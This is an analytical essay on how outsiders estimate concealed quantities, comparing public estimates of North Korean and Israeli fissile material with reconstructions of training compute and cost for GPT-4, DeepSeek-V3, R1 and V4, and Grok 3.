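The photographs confirmed the 28 cascades but not the number of machines, and estimates based on them differ by a factor of two. VERTIC's analysis, summarised in Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*, gives about 9,184 machines in 28 cascades, making around 160 kg a year. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites an expert's estimate of about 4,600 machines, also in 28 cascades. The larger count is exactly twice Lewis and Lair's 4,592, so the disagreement appears to be about whether each cascade has 164 machines or 328.

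38 North also cites another expert's estimate of 100 to 200 kg a year. At 4 SWU each, 4,600 machines would make about 95 kg, just below that range. Reaching 200 kg would take either VERTIC's higher machine count or machines about twice as productive.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) uses VERTIC's analysis to put total capacity at about 100,000 SWU a year, rounded up from 90,900, and potential output at 375 kg of HEU a year. Dividing 90,900 by 375 gives 242 SWU per kilogram instead of 193. VERTIC must be assuming that North Korea extracts more of the uranium-235 from its feed, or that its cascades waste some of their separative work. At 193 SWU per kilogram, the same plants would make about 470 kg a year.

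Kim said during the visit that capacity for weapon-grade material had more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. Lewis and Lair's figures give 159 kg a year for the halls that existed at the end of 2020. The two annexes finished since then and their estimate for the new hall bring the total to about 320 kg, almost exactly double. Using VERTIC's estimate for the new hall instead gives about 390 kg. Kim's remark fits the larger total slightly better, but it is a boast and too imprecise to decide between them.

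### Which assumptions separate the estimates

| Date | Estimate from | Plutonium (kg) | HEU (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | Institute for Science and International Security (2015) | 30–34 | 100 or 240, depending on scenario |
| End of 2016 | Albright | 33 | 175 or 645 |
| End of 2020 | Hecker, in 38 North | 25–48 | 600–950 |
| End of 2022 | Albright, amount produced | 56–70 | 1,425–2,185 |
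| Start of 2025 | IPFM, in Kristensen and Korda | 40 | 330–1,860 |
| September 2025 | South Korea's unification minister | none | up to 2,000 |
| End of 2025 | VERTIC, amount produced | none | up to 1,800–2,600 |

Hecker and Albright nearly agree on how fast North Korea was making HEU. Albright assumes 7,000 to 10,000 machines from 2015 onwards. The middle of that range, at 4 SWU per machine per year, would make 176 kg a year, compared with Hecker's 175 kg. Their stockpile estimates differ because they assume different production histories. Hecker's 600 to 950 kg is only about three and a half to five and a half years of production at his rate. Albright assumes that 6,000 to 8,000 machines ran from 2010 to 2015, and that a second plant started between 2006 and 2010.

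Adding two more years at 175 kg a year to Hecker's range gives 950 to 1,300 kg for the end of 2022, still below Albright's minimum of 1,425 kg. Part of the gap arises because Albright estimates everything North Korea had produced. Before calculating how many weapons it could make, he subtracts 30% for losses, material still in processing and reserves. That leaves about 1,240 kg, within Hecker's extended range. But material in processing or in reserve is still part of the stock, so only the losses should be subtracted when comparing the two estimates.

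IPFM's range is the widest because it extrapolates from several independent estimates with different assumptions about the plants. Its low end, 330 kg, is hard to reconcile with the photographs. At Lewis and Lair's estimated capacities, the three Yongbyon halls alone would have produced about 1,100 kg by the start of 2025. For the total to be as low as 330 kg, Yongbyon would have had to use most of its capacity for reactor fuel or stand idle most of the time, and Kangson would have had to contribute almost nothing.

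The South Korean figure is probably not an independent check on these estimates. Arab News' *North Korea could have up to 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium* (2025) quotes the minister as attributing the 2,000 kg to intelligence agencies and describing the material as over 90% pure. According to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Kim Reasserts Nuclear Priority as Seoul Warns of 2,000 Kg HEU*, officials later said the number came from civilian experts and not from new intelligence. If so, it repeats estimates like those in the table. The minister also said that centrifuges were running at four sites, which may be more informative. Lewis and Lair list halls at only two, so either he counted some of these halls as separate sites or there are plants that nobody has publicly identified.

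Much of this disagreement is not visible in warhead estimates. Hecker thought 45 was the most likely number that North Korea could have built by 2021, Albright's combined estimate for the end of 2022 was also about 45, and Kristensen and Korda estimate about 60 for January 2026. Albright starts from roughly twice as much HEU as Hecker but gets a similar number because his average includes arsenals of more complex weapons, some of which need more uranium each.

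### Why the plutonium range is narrow

Analysts disagree more about North Korea's HEU than about its plutonium. Their plutonium estimates agree once tests and losses are taken into account, but their HEU estimates can fall outside one another's ranges, and Albright's own HEU estimate nearly quadrupled when he added a plant. This difference is less apparent in each analyst's own ranges. Albright's is about ±11% for plutonium and ±21% for HEU, and Hecker's is proportionally wider for plutonium than for HEU.

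All of North Korea's plutonium has come from one reactor, whose cooling makes it hard to hide (cooling also makes large AI data centres hard to hide). Analysts know where the reactor is, so they only have to estimate its output. Visitors have read its power from its dials, and it can make at most about 6 kg of plutonium a year, so a mistake about one year's operation changes the estimated total by less than 10%. But an analyst who misses an enrichment plant leaves out its output for every year it has run.

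Uncertainty about HEU also affects the weapon count more than uncertainty about plutonium. Albright's plutonium estimate spans 14 kg, enough for about three weapons at 5 kg each, while his HEU estimate spans 760 kg, enough for about thirty at 25 kg each. Plutonium, the better-known quantity, can limit the total only if North Korea puts it in every warhead. Albright calculated that North Korea would then have had enough for 17 to 23 weapons at the end of 2023, compared with 59 to 104 if it made simple weapons from either material.

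The plutonium estimate may soon become less certain. The new light-water reactor at Yongbyon, designed for 100 MWt, started up in late 2023. Albright thinks it could make about 20 kg of plutonium a year once it is fully operational, more than three times the old reactor's maximum. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the new reactor's fuel may already contain several kilograms, but no one can calculate the amount without knowing the power at which the reactor has been running.

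## GPT-4: an estimate built on leaked details

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size, the amount of training data or the hardware used. Most analysts now put its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that comes from reports in the summer of 2023 that relied on unnamed sources. The estimate is probably of the right order of magnitude, but the usual argument for it, that two separate calculations give nearly the same total, is weaker than it looks.

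### The reports of summer 2023

In June 2023 George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes a reply from Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the widely used AI software PyTorch, who wrote that he might have heard the same and that people shared such information but didn't want to say it in public.

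A much fuller account followed on 10 July from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", without naming them. The detailed figures were behind a paywall, but they soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin, and a GitHub user, ykk648 (2023), posted a copy under the same title the next day. The copy is unofficial but probably faithful. Its opening matches the free part of the original, and SemiAnalysis repeated its total in a later article. It contains these figures:

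- GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Each token passes through two of them and through about 55 billion shared parameters, which makes 277 billion active parameters, rounded to 280 billion.
- OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. That number includes repeats, since the model read the text data twice and the code four times.
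- The run took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s, an NVIDIA chip, at 32 to 36% utilization.
- The total was about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Decoder treated the leak as confirming most of what Hotz and others had said. The two accounts agree on total size, since 8 × 220 and 16 × 111 are within 1% of each other, but they disagree on structure, and training compute depends on how many parameters each token uses. If each token used two of Hotz's larger experts, 440 billion parameters would be active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With one expert per token, it would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chintala's remark suggests that the same rumour had reached many people in the industry, so several of them repeating it adds little evidence.

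### Two calculations from one article

The leaked details are enough for both standard methods. The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, so with the middle of the reported duration the hardware method gives:

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Counting operations gives:

6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The results differ by less than 4%. Agreement between these methods is normally good evidence, but only when their inputs come from different sources. Here the chip count, training days, utilization, parameter count and token count all come from one article.

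The reported utilization of 32 to 36% was probably calculated from the total FLOP. Running 25,000 A100s at peak speed for 100 days, the longest reported duration, would give 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ is 32% of that. For 90 days, the shortest, the share is 35%, so the two results nearly match the reported range. The total is itself close to the 2.16 × 10²⁵ that the operation count gives with the unrounded 277 billion parameters. If the writers or their sources took the total from the operation count and then calculated the utilization from the total, putting 33% into the hardware formula only recovers the operation count, and the close agreement checks only the arithmetic.

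A later change to the chip count supports the same conclusion. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), also for SemiAnalysis, gave the same total and the same 90 to 100 days, but with about 20,000 A100s. With a fifth fewer chips, a hardware estimate should fall by a fifth. The total stayed the same, so the implied utilization has to rise.

| Account | Chips | Days | Total (FLOP) | Utilization this implies |
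|---|---|---|---|---|
| ykk648's copy, July 2023 | 25,000 | 90–100 | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 32–35% |
| Hotz, August 2023 | 25,000 | about 90 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 49% |
| Patel and Nishball, June 2024 | 20,000 | 90–100 | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 40–44% |

Hotz's figures come from his blog post *A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023), which gives the total without mentioning utilization. His chip count and number of days match the leak, so the whole 40% difference comes from an unstated assumption.

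The 40 to 44% utilization implied by the 2024 figures is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article, which attributed extremely low utilization to frequent failures and slow connections between parts of the cluster. It is also high by the standard of the 2024 article, in which Patel and Nishball wrote that AI labs were reaching up to 40% in 16-bit formats on the H100, NVIDIA's next generation of chip, when training trillion-parameter models. Either the 20,000-chip figure is too low or the run went better than the 2023 article suggested.

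An analyst can avoid the circularity by replacing the leaked utilization with 30 to 50%, the range Epoch AI considers typical. The hardware method then gives 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 25,000 chips and 1.5 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ for 20,000. The operation count falls inside both ranges, so the two methods agree loosely, but this agreement still depends on SemiAnalysis's sources having been right about everything else.

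The leaked details fit together better than those of a careless rumour would. The copy describes OpenAI splitting the model across groups of 120 chips (8 × 15). At two bytes per parameter, 1.8 trillion parameters come to 30 GB per chip, which fits in the 40 GB of memory on the smaller version of the A100. This makes outright invention less likely, but it does not show that the sources had the correct numbers. The copy also contains slips. It gives the work of processing one token as 560 trillion operations, but 280 billion parameters at two operations each need only 560 billion. Its cost of $63 million at $1 per chip-hour implies 105 days on 25,000 chips, slightly longer than the reported run.

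### Evidence from outside the leak

Patel and Wong's argument rests partly on GPT-4's response speed, which any user could observe. To produce a token, a chip has to read every active parameter from its memory, so the memory's speed limits how large a model can be and still answer at a useful pace. They calculated that a server with eight H100s could manage about 300 billion parameters at 33 tokens a second. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed, on older chips and at a low price, so they concluded that the model must use only a fraction of its parameters for each token. This supports a figure near 280 billion active parameters, but only loosely, because by their own account 8 tokens a second is enough for an average reader, and at that speed the limit would be about four times higher. The speed of the finished model also doesn't indicate how many tokens OpenAI trained it on.

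Models with published details give a better check on the total. Epoch AI calculates 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from their parameter counts and dataset sizes. Patel and Nishball considered both models roughly equal to GPT-4 in capability. If OpenAI turned compute into capability about as efficiently as NVIDIA and Meta did two years later, GPT-4 needed a similar amount. It may have needed more, since developers tend to become more efficient over time. It may also have needed less, since Patel and Nishball thought GPT-4 had the better architecture.

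Comparisons of this kind are imprecise. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models for which it already had a figure, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error ran up to a factor of 5. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Still, the benchmark comparison is the only evidence on GPT-4's total compute that clearly does not depend on the leak.

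In March 2024 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that training a model with trillions of parameters on trillions of tokens would take "30 billion quadrillion" operations, or 3 × 10²⁵, according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. The description fits GPT-4 as SemiAnalysis had reported it, but it would fit other models too. NVIDIA made the A100s, so Huang could have had his own information about the run. But the leaked figures had been public for eight months by then, and Hotz had published the same number, so Huang may instead have been relying on public reports.

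Inflection, a rival developer, said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the preceding model, Inflection-2. Because Inflection-2.5 performed better, Epoch AI assumed that it had used at least as much. Combined with the 40% claim, that assumption implies that GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 40% claim is independent evidence only if Inflection knew OpenAI's real figure, and the company may have relied on the published estimate.

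### A range of 31 times

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on hardware and training duration. Its methods page uses GPT-4 as the example of a "Speculative" entry, because Epoch AI could only roughly estimate those inputs from second-hand reports. For GPT-4, that label implies a 90% interval of 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Neither end of that interval is believable. To perform the upper estimate's computation in 95 days at 33% utilization, OpenAI would have needed a cluster with a peak of 240 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. More than a year after GPT-4's release, Patel and Nishball wrote that several companies were racing to build clusters of 100,000 H100s, which would have a peak of 99 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. The reported cluster could have performed the lower estimate's computation in about three days. The lower estimate is also only about a quarter of the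 compute Google used to train PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters and 0.78 trillion training tokens, which GPT-4 outperformed.

The interval therefore describes a category of database entries better than it describes GPT-4. The *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier Epoch AI document, used "Speculative" only to mean that an estimate relied on several assumptions that could be wrong, and attached no numbers to the label. On its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI instead labels the GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision" and uses "Speculative" mostly for models such as OpenAI's o1, for which it gives no figure.

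If the leaked chip counts and durations are correct, utilization of 30 to 50% gives a total between about 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵, a little over a twofold range. That range is too narrow because it leaves out the chance that the sources were wrong. A range of a factor of five either way, from 4 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, would be easier to defend. It matches the larger errors in Epoch AI's benchmark tests, and even its upper end does not require hardware that nobody had at the time.

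### GPT-4 as a unit of measurement

The width of the range matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold, and the central estimate for GPT-4 is only twice that. If the estimate followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-4 exceeded the threshold would be about 64% with an interval of a factor of 31, and about 78% with a factor of five. Epoch AI counts GPT-4 among 33 models that it estimates to be above the threshold. It lists another 22 that it believes are below but cannot rule out, including some whose intervals overlap the threshold. GPT-4's interval also overlaps the threshold, although its central estimate is above it.

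Most people who cite the figure, including some at Epoch AI, leave out the range. Lee (2025), in the Epoch AI article *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days it took to train GPT-4. The article states that duration as fact, although it comes from the leak. With the range that Epoch AI's label implies, the 23 runs could be anywhere from fewer than one to about 700. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projects that chip supply could allow training runs 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4, a range that reflects uncertainty about chip manufacturing but treats GPT-4's compute as fixed.

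This matters little to readers who use GPT-4 only as a rough sense of scale, but the figure also goes into cost estimates, where it is harder to spot. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the final training run cost $40 million in lost hardware value and energy. For 25,000 chips, the purchase price works out to $32,000 each, including servers and networking. At that price, SemiAnalysis's later count of 20,000 chips would lower the total to $640 million. The paper then applies a growth rate of 2.4 times a year to the $40 million, and projects that the most expensive model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. It gives an interval for the growth rate but not for the starting point.

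The estimated cost of GPT-4 depends more on what is included than on any plausible error in the chip count. Cottier and colleagues put the compute for a model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. For GPT-4 that would be 2.5 to 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and including it raises their estimate of the hardware cost from $40 million to $90 million. *Report on frontier model training* gives about $60 million for renting the hardware for the final run, and half a billion dollars for GPT-4 as a whole, based on OpenAI's reported spending and investment. Both of the report's figures circulate as the cost of GPT-4.

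### One witness in the Negev, unnamed sources in California

Estimates of Israel's plutonium rely on Mordechai Vanunu much as estimates of GPT-4's training compute rely on SemiAnalysis. Two calculations from one source can agree and still mislead, as they did for Dimona. The higher flow rate Vanunu gave and his count of plutonium buttons implied nearly the same yearly output, but the reconstruction that IPFM now uses roughly halves that figure on engineering grounds.

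Outsiders could make that correction because Vanunu's notes let them choose a different flow rate, and because they had other evidence to compare with his account. SemiAnalysis published its conclusions without the evidence behind them, so a reader cannot tell which numbers came from someone at OpenAI, which came from a supplier, and which Patel and Wong worked out themselves. When SemiAnalysis's chip count fell from 25,000 to 20,000, outsiders could not tell whether a source had corrected the number or someone had rounded it.

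## DeepSeek-V3: a published figure and what it leaves out

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the type and number of chips, the hours they ran, the model's size and the amount of training data, all of which OpenAI had kept private for GPT-4. From these figures, which are consistent with one another, anyone can calculate that the final training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. The argument that followed was mostly about the report's cost figure of $5.576 million, which many people took to be the cost of developing the model.

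### How the figures fit together

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's cost figure assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

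| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Counting operations gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware method needs the chip's peak speed, which is 990 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format. If all the chips had run at that speed the whole time, they would have performed:

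2,788,000 × 3,600 × (990 × 10¹²) = 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Dividing the operation count by this gives an implied utilization of 33%. Using only the pre-training hours, which correspond to the 14.8 trillion tokens, gives 35%. Both are within the 30 to 50% range that Epoch AI considers typical.

### The wrong peak speed

However, DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculation for V3's training in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip is twice as fast as in BF16. It kept sensitive parts, such as attention and the output layer, in 16-bit or 32-bit formats. Measured against the FP8 peak, the run's utilization was only about 17%.

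Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gives 23% for the same run. The figure differs because Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the chip, a plug-in card with a lower peak speed than the SXM modules that NVIDIA builds into its own servers.

| Version of the H800 | Peak in BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | Implied utilization | Peak in FP8 (trillion FLOP/s) | Implied utilization |
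|---|---|---|---|---|
| SXM | 990 | 35% | 1,980 | 17% |
| PCIe | 750 | 46% | 1,500 | 23% |

DeepSeek probably had SXM modules, because its report describes servers in which NVSwitch connects eight chips. NVIDIA's PCIe cards normally connect only in pairs. V3's training mixed FP8 and BF16, so utilization was somewhere between 17 and 35%. If a fifth of the operations were in BF16, it would be about 21%.

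Suppose DeepSeek had published its chip-hours but not the model's size or token count. An analyst who assumed BF16 and 30 to 50% utilization would have estimated 3.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the operation count. If the analyst had known that DeepSeek used FP8 and doubled the peak speed to match, the estimate would have been 6.0 to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.8 to 3 times too high. Knowing the format would have made the estimate worse because typical utilization rates come mostly from runs in 16-bit formats. The method works only if the peak speed and the utilization rate refer to the same format.

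This could affect estimates for other developers too. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates* that leading American labs had been training in FP8 for some time. Those labs rarely publish their formats, so outsiders have to guess which peak speed applies.

Epoch AI attributes the low utilization, around 20%, to the communication a mixture-of-experts model requires. The chips have to send each token's data to the chips holding the experts that will process it. V3 uses eight experts per token in each of 58 layers, and each expert receives 7,168 two-byte numbers per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 10²⁰ bytes, which the 2,048 chips would need about 11 days to send at 50 gigabytes per second per chip. Training requires several more transfers of similar size, so communication alone could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run.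 DeepSeek avoided this by overlapping communication with calculation and by sending each token to at most four servers per layer.

### What consistency can rule out

DeepSeek released V3's weights, the values of its parameters, so outsiders can check the model's size. Using the published configuration file, Epoch AI multiplied 58 layers by 256 experts per layer by the size of each expert, getting about 654 billion parameters. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 20 billion of those parameters. Adding the 17 billion parameters outside the experts gives about 37 billion used per token, which matches the figure DeepSeek reported.

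Nobody can determine the token count or the chip-hours from the weights. The token count is plausible, since Epoch AI's figure for Llama 3.1 405B implies that Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. DeepSeek probably calculated that total from the rounded rate, in which case the total may leave out time when the cluster was idle. Any omission is probably small, because DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

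The consistency check tests only the ratio between tokens and chip-hours. Different errors would have different effects on the implied utilization, here measured against the FP8 peak of the SXM version:

- If DeepSeek had used three times the chip-hours it reported, the real utilization would have been about 6%, which is hard to believe of engineers who put so much work into efficiency.
- If it had trained on twice as many tokens in the reported time, utilization would have been 35%. That is high for this kind of model but possible.
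- If it had understated both by half, utilization would still be 17%, and the check would show nothing wrong.

Doubters argued that V3 performed too well for its reported compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and scored clearly lower on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's better architecture and possibly better data, and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. Estimating compute from benchmark scores would not settle the question, because that method overstates compute for unusually efficient models, as it did for V3's predecessor, V2.

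Some of V3's performance may also come from computation that other companies paid for. In the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It said it had not added them deliberately and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. A count of V3's training operations includes processing those answers but not generating them.

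A state's declaration of its fissile material has the same limits. Inspectors can check whether the declared plutonium is consistent with the reactor's power and operating days, but they cannot rule out an undeclared plant this way, which is one reason North Korea's 2008 declaration remained in dispute. Outsiders can check V3 more thoroughly than most declarations because they can measure its weights, but they cannot learn from the weights what else DeepSeek trained.

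### The run, the research and the fleet

DeepSeek said in the same report that its $5.576 million covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research or experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Much of the public discussion ignored this. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and investors sold off technology shares, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Patel and colleagues then called the widely quoted $6 million figure "wrong", though they did not dispute the number. They compared it to treating one item on a parts list as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

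The two sides were measuring different things.

| Quantity | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 2.8 million chip-hours | Developer's figure |
| All compute used to develop V3 | perhaps 3.3 to 11 million chip-hours | Final run × 1.2 to 4, the range Cottier and colleagues found for other models |
| What the fleet's 20,000 H800s and H100s could supply in a year | 175 million chip-hours | Patel and colleagues' chip count |

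At DeepSeek's $2 per hour, the middle row comes to between $6.7 million and $22 million. The multiplier may not suit DeepSeek, but the V3 report shows how quickly experiments can add up. Before the final run, DeepSeek tested FP8 training on two smaller models for about 1 trillion tokens and compared the results with BF16. The models were similar in size to its earlier V2-Lite and V2, which have 2.4 billion and 21 billion active parameters. If DeepSeek trained both models in both formats for the full trillion tokens, this test took about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or almost 9% of the final run. A dozen tests of that size would have used as much compute as the final run. Patel and colleagues also point out that a team spent several months developing the memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek introduced with V2 and used again in V3.

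The fleet figure can only set an upper limit on research compute. Patel and colleagues counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and the rest of the 50,000 were mostly H20s, a weaker chip, many of them still on order. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading, serving users and research. Estimating the cost of V3 from the fleet has the same problem as estimating a plutonium stock from a reactor's power without knowing how often it ran or whether it was making something else.

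Part of the dollar gap comes from comparing the cost of renting chips with the cost of buying them. Patel and colleagues' totals work out to about $32,000 per chip, including the server. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $66 million to buy, twelve times the rental cost of the run. The hardware and the training compute, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, are the same in both cases.

People continued to confuse these quantities. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it was unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions American firms need. He correctly said that the figure excludes earlier experiments, but wrongly said that it excludes post-training, for which DeepSeek's total includes $10,000. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model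 cost just $294,000* reports estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The upper end is too high for either the final run or the research budget implied by Cottier and colleagues' multiplier, and is closer to the cost of a fleet of chips.

Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. A legal threshold for training compute usually concerns a particular model, so the final run is the natural starting point. Estimating the cost of building a comparable model from scratch requires counting the research compute as well. US officials enforcing export controls care most about the fleet, and they had suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s without authorization. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA confirmed the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect, but this does not cover the H100s that Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek also had.

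### What DeepSeek later disclosed about R1

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately because it would reveal that the company had more chips than it admitted. DeepSeek published the figure in September 2025 in the *Nature* supplement, and it is also in the current version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training used 512 H800s for 198 hours to make R1-Zero, an intermediate model, and for about 80 hours to make R1. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1 added about 5% to V3's chip-hours.

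These numbers also exclude DeepSeek's first trial of the method, which used A100s and a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Journal referees do not normally inspect a company's chip logs, so the figure still depends on DeepSeek's own reporting.

If the figure is right, it offers a rare chance to check an outside estimate. In January 2025 Epoch AI had estimated that R1 cost about $1 million to train on top of V3, 3.4 times the later figure. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to each question and training rewards the better ones. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, with answers averaging 4,000 tokens. It used 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the usual 6, because V3's attention needs extra arithmetic when the model writes long answers. These assumptions gave 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP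 for R1-Zero.

That estimate cannot be right if the published chip-hours are correct. Even at the full FP8 peak speed of the SXM version, 512 chips could perform only 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 198 hours, so reaching Epoch AI's count would require 84% utilization. With the PCIe version, which Epoch AI had assumed, it would require more than 100%.

The error most likely comes from the number of answers per step. Epoch AI had named this as its biggest uncertainty but expected to be off by about a factor of two. It had assumed 65,536 answers per step, while *DeepSeek-R1* gives 512 for a related model with 32 billion parameters (32 questions with 16 answers each). If R1-Zero also used 512 and the other assumptions were right, its training took only 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of what the chips could have performed.

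The chip-hours therefore give a fairly precise estimate of R1's cost but leave its compute uncertain by a factor of more than 100. Generating answers one token at a time tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, so analysts cannot simply apply the utilization of a pre-training run. This problem matters more for newer models, whose developers often spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning.

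### V4 and a threshold

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. The largest version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Kili Technology, a company that sells data-labelling services, gives the training data as 32 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives:

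6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) = 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is almost three times V3's compute, mostly because DeepSeek trained V4 on more than twice as many tokens. DeepSeek itself says V4 trails the leading models by about three to six months (Fortune, 2026).

The V4-Pro estimate is 6% below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. For V3, the training stages after pre-training added 4.7% to the chip-hours, and R1 added another 5.5% of the pre-training hours. Similar additions could take V4-Pro over the threshold if they used the chips as efficiently as pre-training did. Kili Technology reports that DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different subjects and then used their outputs to train V4. Whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold may therefore depend on whether the count includes the specialists' compute.

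## Grok 3 and Grok 4: estimates from a known data centre

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that SpaceX later acquired, trained its models Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. Epoch AI puts their training compute at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twenty times its figure for GPT-4. The evidence for the size of the site is good, but the evidence for the size of the runs is thinner. The running time reported for Grok 3 supports a figure nearer 2 to 3.6 × 10²⁶.

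### Where 4.6 × 10²⁶ comes from

Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* bases its entry for Grok 3 on how long xAI trained the model on a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, and on xAI's statements that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used around 15 times more than Grok 2. xAI has not published a FLOP figure.

| Input | Value for Grok 3 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
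| Number of chips | 100,000 H100s | Stated by xAI and Musk |
| Running time | 83 to about 125 days | Worked out from reported dates and chip-hours |
| Utilization | not published | Assumed |
| Compute relative to Grok 2 | 10 to 15 times | Stated loosely |
| Share spent on reinforcement learning | not published | xAI called the scale "unprecedented" |

Outsiders did not observe any of these inputs directly. Satellite images show that the building exists and roughly how much heat it can shed, but everything specific to Grok 3 came from the company.

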